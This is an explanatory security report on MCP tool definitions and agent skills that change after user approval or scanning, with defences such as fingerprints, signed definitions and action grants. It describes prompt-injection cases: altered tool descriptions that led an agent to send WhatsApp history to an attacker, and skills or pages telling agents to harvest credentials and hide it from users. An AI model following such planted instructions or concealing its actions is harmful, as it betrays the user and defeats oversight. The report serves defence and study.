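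## Tool connections that change after the user approves them

Once the insurer's engineers have pinned a model to a commit, its files stay the same. They can't pin the MCP server that looks up repair prices, because its operator runs the code and sends the tool definitions again whenever the assistant requests them. If the MCP client passes these definitions to the model without comparing them with the ones the user approved, the model may receive definitions the user never approved.

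### From connecting to listing the tools again

In this example, the server offers a tool called find_price. The table lists the steps from the client's first contact with the server and marks where the model can read text that the user hasn't seen.

| Step | What happens | Text the model may read unseen by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | The client starts a local program or contacts a web address | None |
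| List | The server returns its tool definitions | None, if the client waits for approval |
| Show | The application displays some or all of each definition | None, if the client waits for approval |
| Approve | The user accepts find_price | Any part of the definition that the screen left out |
| Call | The model calls find_price, and the server returns a price | The server's result |
| Notice | The server reports that its list has changed | None, since the notice doesn't contain the new text |
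| List again | The client fetches the list and passes it to the model | Every new or altered definition |

Older accounts of MCP describe a handshake that opens a session, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed both. In September, *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) still described that revision as the latest. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so connecting means little more than sending the first request. Without sessions, a client has no obvious moment to check the tool definitions once and for all, so it has to check every tool list it receives.

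The approval screen may not show users everything the model receives. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, applications "should" make clear which tools the model can use, but they don't have to display the whole tool definition. Even if they do, users may not see all of it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) demonstrates text that is invisible on the approval screen but still reaches the model. A basic filter missed four of the eight concealment techniques in the paper's tests.

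The specification also says clients should show users a tool's inputs before calling it, and a person should always be able to refuse a call. These protections apply to individual calls. A user who confirms a call to find_price sees the make and model of a car, but not the sentence that the operator added to the tool's description last night.

The Model Context Protocol's rules about changed tool definitions mostly aim to keep clients from using an outdated list. To receive notices of changes, a client must open a listening stream and request them, and a server may support only some of the types requested. Under the protocol's *Caching* (2026), a notice makes the client's stored list out of date immediately, even if the suggested storage period hasn't ended, and the client should fetch the list again when it next needs it. None of these rules requires the client to ask the user for approval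 again. In one case tested in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, a server changed a tool's description between two listings, after the user had approved the harmless version, and the protocol did not require a new approval.

Clients handle the notices differently. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, by Sørnes and Zubiaga, made the Zed code editor reload its tools automatically when a notice arrives. Its release note describes this as saving users a restart and doesn't mention asking them to approve the tools again. In *MCP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user complained that Cursor's command-line program ignored such notices until the next restart. Ignoring a notice only delays a malicious change, because the client gets the new list when it restarts.

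Some honest servers send no notice when their tools change. BigCommerce's *tool resynchronization*, which predates the July revision, told developers that an agent's stored list stayed out of date until the agent fetched it again or received an error. A client therefore can't assume that nothing has changed just because it has received no notice, and a malicious operator has good reason not to send one.

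### A fact-of-the-day tool that redirected WhatsApp messages

In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025), the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that used an altered tool description. The researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server that let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

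When the attacker's server first started, it sent an accurate one-line description, which the user approved. From the second launch on, it sent a different description under the same tool name. The new description contained instructions for the agent to use the WhatsApp tool to send messages containing the user's earlier conversations to the attacker's number. The agent followed them, and the chat history left the user's account as an ordinary WhatsApp message. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent this because the attacker was the recipient, and encryption protects messages only in transit.

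The attack only required the agent to read the fact-of-the-day tool's description, not to call the tool, so the user saw no confirmation request for it after the change. Invariant Labs also points out that isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the machine would not have stopped the attack. That server only sent text, and the harmful actions went through the trusted WhatsApp server.

The user had one chance to stop the attack, when Cursor, which the researchers used, asked for confirmation before sending the WhatsApp message. But the confirmation window showed only a phone number without a name and what looked like a message saying "Hi". The stolen conversations were further to the right, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. A user who checked the number against their contacts could have noticed the attack, though people who rely on a contact list seldom know their friends' numbers.

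The attacker's server could also have sent the altered description only for a few hours, or only to certain users. A reviewer who connected at another time, or from another account, would have received the harmless one.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the malicious server and put the instructions in a WhatsApp message to the user. The agent read the message when it listed the user's chats, and leaked the user's contacts. The wording from the first attack did not work here, so the researchers had to adapt it. They suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, perhaps because developers train them to. If so, an attacker who can alter a tool's description has an advantage over one who can only send a message.

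The finding about approval depended on Cursor's software, through which the model received a different description from the one the user had approved. Invariant Labs published no success rate for either attack, and a model released since then may respond differently. The company also sells protection against such attacks. These limitations do not affect the finding about approval.

### How Cursor approved a name and ran a different command

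A few months later, researchers at the security company Check Point found a simpler flaw in Cursor that didn't depend on manipulating a model. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how someone could replace a command after a user had approved it. The title is the flaw's number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

A Cursor project can contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and any arguments for that command. Cursor read this file whenever a user opened the project and asked for approval when it found a new entry. It stored the approval under the entry's name and didn't later check whether the command had changed.

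Suppose a contractor adds an entry called price-lookup to the insurer's shared project, with a command that only prints a word. An engineer opens the project and approves the entry. The contractor then replaces the command with one that gives him remote access to whichever computer runs it. When the engineer next downloads the team's changes or reopens Cursor, Cursor runs the new command without prompting for approval. It runs the command again every time the engineer opens the project, so the contractor regains access if the connection breaks.

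The attacker needed permission to change the shared repository, or access to the account of someone who had it. The victim had to have approved an entry in the configuration file, received the altered version, and opened the project in an affected version of Cursor. The attacker didn't need to have written the original entry, and could have altered a harmless one that the whole team had approved months earlier.

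Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July, and Check Point published its findings on 5 August. Cursor's release notes didn't mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any change to an entry, even one added space, now triggered a new approval request. They described their own demonstration but no real victims.

The fix ties approval to the text of the entry, which solves the reported problem, but the entry may still point to something that can change. If it runs a script by file name, someone can edit the script without changing the entry. If it installs the newest version of a package, the publisher decides what runs. If it contains a web address, the operator of that address can change everything it serves. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the configuration could have stayed the same throughout, so Cursor's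 fix would not have detected the new description.

It is less clear how many comparable products now require new approval when the approved content changes. *MCP-38* claimed in March 2026 that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Cursor's fix doesn't contradict this, because it covers the command that starts a server, not the definitions the server sends. A company choosing a client can test both in a few minutes by approving a harmless server, changing one word in its configuration entry and then one in its tool description, and checking whether the client asks for approval again after each change.

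### Deadbugz and the third call

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for the security company Pillar Security, describes an attempt in August 2026 to spread a server that changed its definitions, this time outside a laboratory. The server, productivity-suite, offered two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it.

The server counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, it began returning different text when the client listed the server's tools or requested one of its prompts, which are ready-made instructions that MCP servers can offer alongside tools. The new text told the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials, command history and the configuration of the user's servers, and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who connected, read the definitions and tried each tool once would have seen only a working text formatter.

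The attacker spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a GitHub project that its maintainers can accept (merge) or reject. On 10 August, one GitHub account submitted 23 related pull requests to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. Of these, 17 added the server's web address to a project's MCP configuration. Another four configured the client to run a script in a hidden folder on the user's machine. That folder is outside the project, so something else would have had to put the script there first. The remaining two proposed adding the server to public directories.

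None of the 23 had been merged through GitHub when Pillar reviewed them. Maintainers or the submitter had closed 19, and four were still open. A maintainer could still have copied a change by hand, and someone could have found the server another way. Fogel names no victims and reports no stolen credentials, but doesn't claim there were none. Deadbugz therefore shows that an attacker tried this method in public, but doesn't show whether it worked.

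The attack required no change to the server's public source code, which already contained both sets of text and the rule for choosing between them. A hash of that code therefore stayed the same even when the running server changed the definitions it sent. The values in this table are invented.

| Moment | Hash of the source code | Fingerprint of the definitions received |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | a41f | 5d20 |
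| After two calls | a41f | 5d20 |
| After three calls | a41f | e933 |

A fingerprint here is a content hash of the definitions a client receives. In the terms used for the four routes, the server's code is unchanged content with a hidden condition, but the client receives new content under an old name. A hash check can therefore detect the change in the definitions even though it would find no change in the code.

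The client that uses the tools also has to check them. The server kept a separate count for each client, so a company scanner that connected every morning, listed the tools and disconnected would have recorded 5d20 every day, while an employee who had used the formatter three times would have received e933.

Deadbugz also appears to break a rule in the July 2026 specification that a server's list of tools must not vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests. A company can use this rule to detect attacks, because a server that sends different definitions to two employees with the same permissions at the same time is either faulty or malicious.

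Pillar confirmed the trigger by reading the source code, so a code review would have revealed it. Most users of a remote server can't read its code, and even published code may differ from what the operator runs.

### Fingerprints and a new approval

Fogel recommends that clients record a fingerprint when the user approves a server, compare it with later definitions, and require a new approval if they differ. The client can do this without any help from the operator. A workable version has four steps:

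1. Fetch the complete list of tools and put the definitions in a fixed order.
2. Compute a hash from each definition exactly as received, including its parameters and any characters the screen can't display.
3. Store the hashes with the user's approval and the server's identity.
4. Repeat the first two steps for every new list, and withhold any new or altered definition from the model until the user has approved it.

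The last step has to come before the model reads the text. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a warning after the client had loaded the new description might have come too late. The client also has to treat a new tool as a change, because its description can redirect tools the user approved earlier.

The Model Context Protocol specification says that servers "should" return tools in the same order each time, which prevents false alarms when a client compares fingerprints of the list, although the client can also sort the tools itself. But a long list may arrive in several pages, and each page can have its own storage period. A client that combined an old page with a new one would compute a fingerprint for a list that the server never offered. The specification advises clients that need a consistent copy to fetch all the pages again from the beginning.

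Checking fingerprints of tool definitions would also have missed half of Deadbugz, because the server returned its malicious instructions through prompts as well. A client needs to apply the same check to prompts, and ideally to anything else from the server that it treats as instructions.

A client could also check the first tool definitions by comparing them with a copy that someone else had reviewed. The obvious place to keep that copy is the public MCP registry, but it has none. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected the whole registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. No record contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one.

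*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry entries for 89 days and found that auditors who mainly recheck servers with a history of changes leave too many others unchecked. It recommends tying each audit to the exact content examined and also checking all servers periodically. This advice suits rug pulls because a patient attacker's server may have no history of changes until the day of the attack.

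The main drawback is the number of harmless changes users would have to review. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%. For a user who had approved 40 tools, about 13 definitions would have changed and nine tools would be gone. The study doesn't tie these percentages to a fixed period, so they can't be converted into a weekly workload, but they are high enough that users may start accepting changes without reading them. A client can make review easier by showing only the words that changed. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a user who had approved a trivia tool would have seen several new lines about sending messages.

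### Signed and versioned definitions

A fingerprint shows that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which a tool's provider signs the whole definition, including its name, description, parameters, version and required permissions. Any change to these requires a new version and a new signature.

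The client first checks the signature against the provider's public key and rejects the tool if it doesn't match. It then looks for an earlier approval:

- If the user has never approved the tool, the client asks.
- If the version is newer than the approved one, the client asks again.
- If the version is the same but the content hash differs, the client records possible tampering and asks again.
- If the version is older, the client follows a policy that may allow it, warn the user or block it.

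The signature protects users from impostors but does little against a rug pull, because the legitimate provider signs the harmful version. To detect a rug pull, ETDI relies on the stored version and hash, much as the fingerprint method does. If the operator of productivity-suite had signed both sets of text in advance under the same version number, both signatures would have been valid, but the hashes would have differed after the third call.

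Suppose a provider fixes a dangerous description in version 5, and an attacker makes the server offer the validly signed version 4 again. In the paper's simplified procedure, the client logs a warning and then stores the older version as approved, unless the client's developer has added a stricter policy. Blocking older versions by default would be safer.

ETDI can also include a hash of the server's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests that the server's underlying service accepts. If the provider adds a new kind of request to that contract, the hash changes and the user has to approve the tool again. The hash reveals only server changes that alter the contract, although Bhatt and colleagues say more broadly that it makes changes on the server visible. In their own example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool keeps the version number 1.0 while its operator changes the code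 to search the user's documents for financial information. If the tool's definition and API contract stay the same, ETDI's hashes do too.

The paper also proposes a policy engine, a separate program that permits or refuses each action according to who requests it, what it would affect and when. This could stop the wallpaper tool from reading documents if the tool can reach them only through the engine. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that these checks would slow calls down and that detailed policies are hard to explain to users. They link to a working prototype but report no measurements, so it isn't known how often ETDI would interrupt people or how many attacks it would stop. ETDI would also need cooperation from tool providers, while a client's developers can add fingerprints on their own.

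### Checking the action instead of the description

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes read malicious text and to limit what it can do afterwards. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested this with a benchmark of 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. The central check requires a grant for every action, which is a record that the user may perform that operation on that particular file, message or other resource. Neither a tool's description nor a click on an approval prompt can create a grant.

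Liu's scripts attempted each harmful action directly, whether or not a real model would have done so. The table compares five configurations. HCP is Liu's system for running tools. The gateway is a separate program, also built for the study, that enforces the same rules.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate workflows completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on actions | 18 | 25 |
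| Connection checks, and a user who approves every prompt | 11 | 24 |
| The same checks, and a user who declines high-risk prompts | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway with the same rules | 0 | 25 |

The middle rows show that approval prompts worked poorly. A user who accepted everything stopped few attacks, and one who refused every risky request lost 11 of the 25 legitimate workflows. Liu wrote the rules, both programs that enforce them and the attacks that test them, so the perfect scores in the last two rows mainly show that the programs work as he designed them to.

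To find out which checks mattered, Liu removed 16 of them from HCP one at a time and reran all 43 cases. Removing the grant check let six attacks through, by far the most. Removing the check on who owns a handle, a reference to stored data, let two through. Seven removals let no new attacks through. One of these only switched off record-keeping, and separate tests aimed at the other six each exposed an unsafe or invalid action that the main benchmark had missed.

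None of the benchmark's listed cases involves a server that swaps a definition after approval, but the results are still relevant to such attacks because a grant doesn't depend on what the model has read or when. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a grant to message one named relative would have blocked the message to the attacker's number, while a grant to message anyone would have allowed it.

Liu found the same weakness in tests with real MCP servers. Both systems blocked writes to files that had no grant, but allowed a secret to go to a permitted destination if the agent included it as ordinary text. A stricter rule blocked anything the agent tried to send outside after reading something sensitive, which stopped the secret but also an unrelated note. Passing the agent a handle instead of the secret avoided this problem, as long as the agent hadn't already learned the secret another way. Handles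 work better for copying files than for summarising a conversation, which the agent has to read.

The checks took little time. In two rounds of measurement, HCP added 0.26 and 0.31 milliseconds to a file copy that otherwise took about 2.3 milliseconds. The checks had a larger effect on how many tasks the agents completed. In a follow-up with three models and no attacks, the agents finished 68 of 69 tasks without the checks, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP.

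Liu also tested whether live models would follow malicious instructions. In the first test, gpt-6.1-sol received the instructions in 141 of 144 sessions and never attempted the attack. deepseek-v4-pro completed four attacks when there were no checks. With checks, it made 10 harmful calls, and both systems blocked all of them. In the follow-up, none of the three models tried to achieve the attacker's goal.

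These results are encouraging, but the malicious text was in the data that tools returned, not in tool definitions. If Invariant Labs is right that models give more weight to definitions than to returned data, the results may understate the danger of an altered definition.

### When the behaviour changes but the definition does not

None of the defences described so far checks what a server's code does after it receives a call. When postmark-mcp began secretly copying emails, its definition didn't change, so a fingerprint would have matched and an ETDI signature would have remained valid. A grant to send a particular email to a particular customer would also have allowed the call, because the server's code added the extra recipient afterwards. Liu's study excludes this kind of attack by assuming that the local code that carries out a call accurately reports what it will do.

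Even an update made without malicious intent can change what the same tool call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) tested standard releases of several MCP servers. If a request to create a repository doesn't specify who can see it, version 1.4 of GitHub's server makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. The two versions' definitions differ, so a fingerprint can distinguish them, but only if the client checks at the right moment. If the agent prepares its request using version 1.4 and the operator switches back to version 1.3 before the request arrives, the agent publishes code that it meant to keep private. Specifying the repository's visibility in the request avoids this problem.

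The paper found a similar difference between two test releases of Microsoft's Azure server, the older of which left a new resource open to the public network by default. It also reports that the same call to the reference Git server could have different security effects in two releases even though the relevant definition was identical, so a fingerprint can't detect the difference.

A client can look for such changes by testing what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated a fixed set of calls over 77 days and compared the answers with the initial ones. Some tools behaved consistently, some varied within a stable range, and some moved steadily away from their original behaviour. In one case, the measured difference rose from 0.10 after a day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, while the version pin showed no change.

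Not every difference is suspicious. A tool that lists accessible folders reached 1.00 because something had changed on the researchers' own computer, and a price service should give different answers when prices change. *ProbeID* therefore treats a steady drift as a reason to check a tool again, and leaves the decision to block it to a separate rule.

Calling the tool repeatedly would probably not have revealed the postmark-mcp backdoor, since the tool still reported that it had sent the email. The tester would have had to monitor what the server sent out as well as what it returned. A server can also detect a test, or wait longer than the tester does, as productivity-suite did with its three calls.

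If the server runs on the user's machine, the client can pin its package, but pinning does not remove harmful code already in the package. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), the same local process usually receives the input to every call in a session. A hidden routine could therefore combine information the user supplied for separate tasks.

Confinement can limit the damage by allowing a server to contact only certain network destinations. This would stop a price-lookup tool from sending files to an unknown address. But an email tool has to contact its email service, and it can add a hidden recipient to a permitted request. To catch this, the confinement software would have to read each request and compare its recipients with those the user approved.

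When somebody else hosts the server, the insurer can watch only its own side of the connection, but it still controls what it sends. A request for a repair price needs the make and model of the car and the damaged part, but not the customer's name or the claim letter.

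## Agent skills that pass a scan and change later

The insurer's assistant also follows a skill on how to word a refusal. The engineers can pin the skill's files, which they can't do with the price server's code, but the assistant may still get instructions that no scanner approved. The skill's author can change the files between the scan and the download, or the skill can send the assistant to a web page that someone rewrites later.

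### Alexa skills that changed after certification

Add-ons for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, are also called skills. Each has a front end, which includes the phrases a user can say, and a back end, the code that determines the response. Amazon certifies a skill before publishing it, but the developer can change the back end afterwards. Lentzsch and colleagues (2021) analysed 90,194 Alexa skills in *Hey Alexa, is this skill safe?* and, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), found weak vetting and back-end changes after approval.

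An earlier paper, *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020), had tested such a change. The researchers published a skill, then changed how its back end handled the answers "yes" and "no". They left the front end alone, so the altered skill did not go through a second review. They noted that a skill may already have permission to see a user's address, in which case a truthful answer to the question in the title would be useful to a burglar.

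*A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) recommends recertifying a skill whenever its developer changes its front end or back end. It notes that this would slow certification and require companies like Amazon to have access to the back-end code. Registries of agent skills have an advantage because they can read and store every file in a skill's folder, although some store none.

### How a skill reaches an agent

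Most authors keep their skills in GitHub repositories, and users find them through registries. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared three registries. ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw agent, hosts the skills itself and sends users its own copy. Skills.sh, run by the cloud company Vercel, and SkillsDirectory mainly index other people's repositories, and their command-line tools download the files from GitHub. In March 2026, ClawHub offered 18,412 skills, skills.sh 86,800 and SkillsDirectory 36,109.

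The site skills.sh lists a skill when someone installs it with the skills.sh tool and the tool reports the installation. Publishers don't need to log in. Scanners from several outside companies check the listed skills, and the site displays their verdicts.

Suppose a scanner passes the refusal skill on Monday, its author edits the repository on Thursday, and the insurer installs the skill on Friday. A registry that hosts its own copy can deliver the scanned files, but an index that only links to the repository delivers the edited ones, possibly alongside Monday's scan result. Authors do move and delete skills after they are indexed. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 indexed skills were no longer in the repositories where the indexes had listed them.

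### AIR's documentation page

In June 2026 the security firm AIR reported an experiment with a skill called brand-landingpage, presented as a way to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR proposed adding the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. Anyone who judged the skill by its repository then saw the collection's star count. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, according to The Hacker News.

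The skill contained no malicious code. It directed the agent to read the documentation for Stitch's software kit at a web address that AIR controlled, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but it could have done anything the agent had permission to do.

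In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the file on GitHub. Its instructions were for the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative, install the kit if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same about a new and changing product. The only thing wrong with the file was the web address it gave. The file was still online in late September, so whoever controls that address can still give instructions to any agent that follows the skill. If AIR lets the domain expire, a stranger could take control of it.

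AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It based the count on email addresses its script sent back, and nobody outside the firm has confirmed it. The Hacker News notes that AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace and promoted it in the same report. SiliconANGLE repeats AIR's count of more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from unverified outside sources. Many of these sources are legitimate links to documentation, so the count measures how many add-ons someone could attack in this way, not how many are malicious.

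Criminals have used outside pages too. Trend Micro describes a skill that instructed OpenClaw to install a required program from a website, where the agent found instructions that led to password-stealing malware. The antivirus service VirusTotal had labelled the skill benign. A link can also become harmful without the skill's author intending it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that domains that skill authors had used as placeholders in examples were sending some visitors to scam sites.

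### Whether every scanner passed AIR's skill

The Next Web's headline, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, overstates AIR's result, which covers only the scanners AIR tried: Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those used by skills.sh.

One of the skills.sh verdicts is still available. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) records that a scanner called Gen Agent Trust Hub passed the skill on 23 April and rated it safe. The scanner detected the outside link but wrongly identified the address as "the vendor's domain" and described the installation as standard. Comparing the address with Google's real one would have exposed the problem two months before AIR published its report.

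ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) rated a skill called Brand Frontend "suspicious", with medium confidence, on 19 April, which at first seems to contradict AIR. The two skills are very similar. Both interview the user about a brand, generate a page with Stitch and keep their files in a folder called .stitch. By default, both install the software kit for the whole computer unless the user is working inside a project, and both tell the agent never to display the access key.

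Brand Frontend was therefore probably the same skill under another name, or a close copy. But it had a different publisher, and ClawHub's report doesn't give the address of the documentation, so without the file nobody can tell whether the skill pointed to AIR's page. Even if it did, AIR's claim would still hold, because The Hacker News doesn't list ClawHub's own review among the scanners.

ClawHub's reasons had little to do with the attack. It objected that the skill's registry entry didn't mention the access key or the installation step, but found the scope of the instructions acceptable. Such objections are common: *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that ClawHub rated the handling of credentials as fully acceptable in only 33% of its software-engineering skills. A "suspicious" label would therefore probably have deterred few people, though ClawHub also advised users to verify the source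 of the software kit before installing it, and anyone who did so might well have found Google's own site.

### Copied skills on skills.sh

In July 2026 an attacker changed skills after they had begun to collect installs, whereas AIR changed a page outside its skill. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign, which imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The real Paperclip comes with a set of skills, and the attacker copied its whole repository under a similar name.

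| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's repository |
| 5 July | Skills.sh shows the first installs; the skill files still match the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code to the copied program but leaves the skills alone |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide in seven places among the skills |
| 30 July | The attacker adds a script that runs when someone installs the copied program |
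| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the listings and repositories |

The guide contained instructions for the agent to download and run code from the attacker's server. The code searched the machine for files such as login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent what it found to the attacker. Because the code came from the server each time it ran, the attacker could change the attack without editing the skills again.

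The main skill files described legitimate tasks, and the agent opened the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Other skills in the set linked to the main Paperclip skill, which linked to the guide, so a reviewer who opened just one skill might have found nothing wrong. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned against the genuine package.

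The attacker also put malicious packages on PyPI, but outside researchers caught one in under two hours on 13 July and another within an hour on 20 July. The skills, by contrast, remained available for 22 days after they became malicious. Zenity noticed them on 1 August while preparing a conference talk, and both platforms removed them within 12 hours of its report.

By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity says it doesn't know how many victims there were, though TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports the install count under a headline about victims. Vercel counts installs, so someone who installs a skill on two machines presumably counts twice. The total also combines several skills from one repository. Individual skills showed close to 300,000 installs each, so about six of them would account for the total. If most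 users installed the whole set at once, the total counts each of them about six times.

Automation could inflate the number further. The counter relies on reports from the installation tool, and one skill showed 2,264 installs three days after the attacker copied the repository, which is a lot for an unknown account. Zenity neither accuses the attacker of faking installs nor rules it out. Not every installation led to a theft, since an agent that never opened the guide may never have run the code.

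The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* calls patience the trick behind the campaign, but the attacker waited only six days after the first recorded installs before introducing the malicious guide. The skills then trended for the rest of July, so most installs probably came after the change, when even a user's first copy was harmful. Keeping the old version would have protected only the early users. Later users needed a scanner to check the new files before skills.sh offered them.

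### How often scanners raise alarms

Holzbauer and colleagues tested how far users can rely on such scanners. They collected skills from the three registries and directly from GitHub, and had 238,180 after removing duplicates by content hash. They then gathered the registries' own verdicts and added two scanners, one from Cisco and one they built on the language model GPT-5.3. The table gives the share of skills each scanner flagged.

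| Scanner | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.93% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | – |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.76% |
| Snyk | – | 7.69% |
| Socket | – | 3.79% |
| GPT-5.3 scanner | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| Cisco's scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% |

The scanners disagreed about individual skills too. The five that covered skills.sh all checked the same 27,111 skills there. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by exactly one, and 33 by all five.

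The researchers suspected that many alarms were false because scanners check a skill without the project around it. A skill that reads cloud credentials looks alarming alone but makes sense in a repository of cloud-management tools. They drew a random sample of the skills that both the Cisco and GPT-5.3 scanners had rated as high risk, then used a language model to compare each one with its repository's description and code. Of 2,887 skill-repository pairs, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

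The 0.52% is a share of a sample of skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills, though the paper's abstract doesn't make this clear. The other 99.48% may not all have been safe, because the model was given at most 200 lines of the skill and the repository's description, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files, to save money. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and found all of them benign, but a sample of 18 would contain no malicious repositories about 40% of the time even if one in 20 were malicious.

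The method would also have trouble detecting both of the attacks described above. In the 15 cases, the skill matched its repository and the repository itself looked suspicious. AIR's skill was in a popular collection of other people's work, so it might not have met that description. The Paperclip attacker copied a complete, genuine project, so the skills matched the code around them, and the model could have detected the attack only by happening to read one of the altered files. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a convincing repository. They present the context score as a way to decide which alarms to examine first, and it seems useful for that.

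### What disagreement between scanners means

Koc and colleagues studied how three kinds of scanner disagreed on 67,453 skills from 31 May 2026, all of them on ClawHub. VirusTotal runs about seventy antivirus engines on the files, a static analyser looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to help judge what the instructions would let an agent do. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners, and 81.9% of the skills flagged by any scanner were flagged by just one.

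The scanners appear to look for different things. ClawHub combines their results into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills rated malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 14. But SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills rated suspicious. VirusTotal recognises malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector warns about instructions that give an agent too much power, which honest authors often write. Requiring two scanners to agree before blocking a skill would therefore let most of the malware through.

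These percentages compare the scanners with ClawHub's verdicts, which a language model produced after reading the scanners' results. The paper admits that this makes the comparison partly circular. Several of the researchers also work for NVIDIA or for the foundation behind OpenClaw. The low overlap between the three scanners is a firmer finding because it doesn't depend on the verdicts.

The antivirus company ESET counted over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). That is about three in a thousand, roughly the same rate as ClawHub's 206 in 67,453. The match may be a coincidence, since the two counts used different methods. Counting only skills that are still public also omits any that a registry has already removed. An earlier audit by Koi, which Koc and colleagues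 cite, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%.

Each of these counts describes skills at one moment. A scan of the copied Paperclip skills on 5 July would have correctly classified them as clean.

### Storing the files that the scanner read

Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that registries store immutable snapshots, meaning copies that nobody can alter after publication. The registry would scan a copy, record its content hash and send users that same copy. To change a skill, its author would have to publish a new version.

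This would also end a risk to 121 skills that the researchers found in the two indexes. The skills came from seven repositories whose owners had given up their GitHub names, which left them open to the same kind of takeover as abandoned models on Hugging Face. Skills.sh listed 77 and SkillsDirectory listed 44. The most popular had 2,032 downloads, but the median on skills.sh was 25. The number of exposed skills may be higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. The researchers have kept the account names so that nobody else can take them.

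Skills are small enough for registries to store, unlike the pictures in LAION-5B. The bundled files that Koc and colleagues released for ClawHub's skills total 278.9 MB. A registry that keeps old copies has to withdraw any that turn out to be harmful. It also has to tell people who installed them, because removing a listing leaves the files on their machines.

A snapshot would not have helped with AIR's page, because the skill itself never changed. On skills.sh, a snapshot would have made the 11 July edit visible as a new version, but anyone installing the latest version would still have received it.

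### Scanning new versions and linked pages

Registries could scan every new version before offering it, much as the Alexa survey recommended. A scan of all the files on 11 July would have had a good chance of catching the malicious guide, which contained instructions for the agent to turn off a security check on the connection, download a program and run it. Scanning only the main skill files would have missed the guide.

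Holzbauer and colleagues spent just under one cent on each comparison of a skill with its repository, or about a fifth of a cent when they could reuse earlier processing. At those prices, one pass over all 238,180 skills would cost about $2,300, or about $500 with reuse, so cost is not the main obstacle.

Sorting harmless changes from harmful ones is harder. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced 3,159 skills in 856 repositories and found that those with revisions changed often, usually in a rule or a procedure. A registry therefore can't assume that most edits are spelling corrections. If its scanner flags 4% to 42% of skills, authors will face many false alarms and users may learn to ignore the warnings. Comparing each version with the previous one would help. In the Paperclip case, a reviewer would have seen the same new file appear in seven places, with a command to run code from an unfamiliar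 server.

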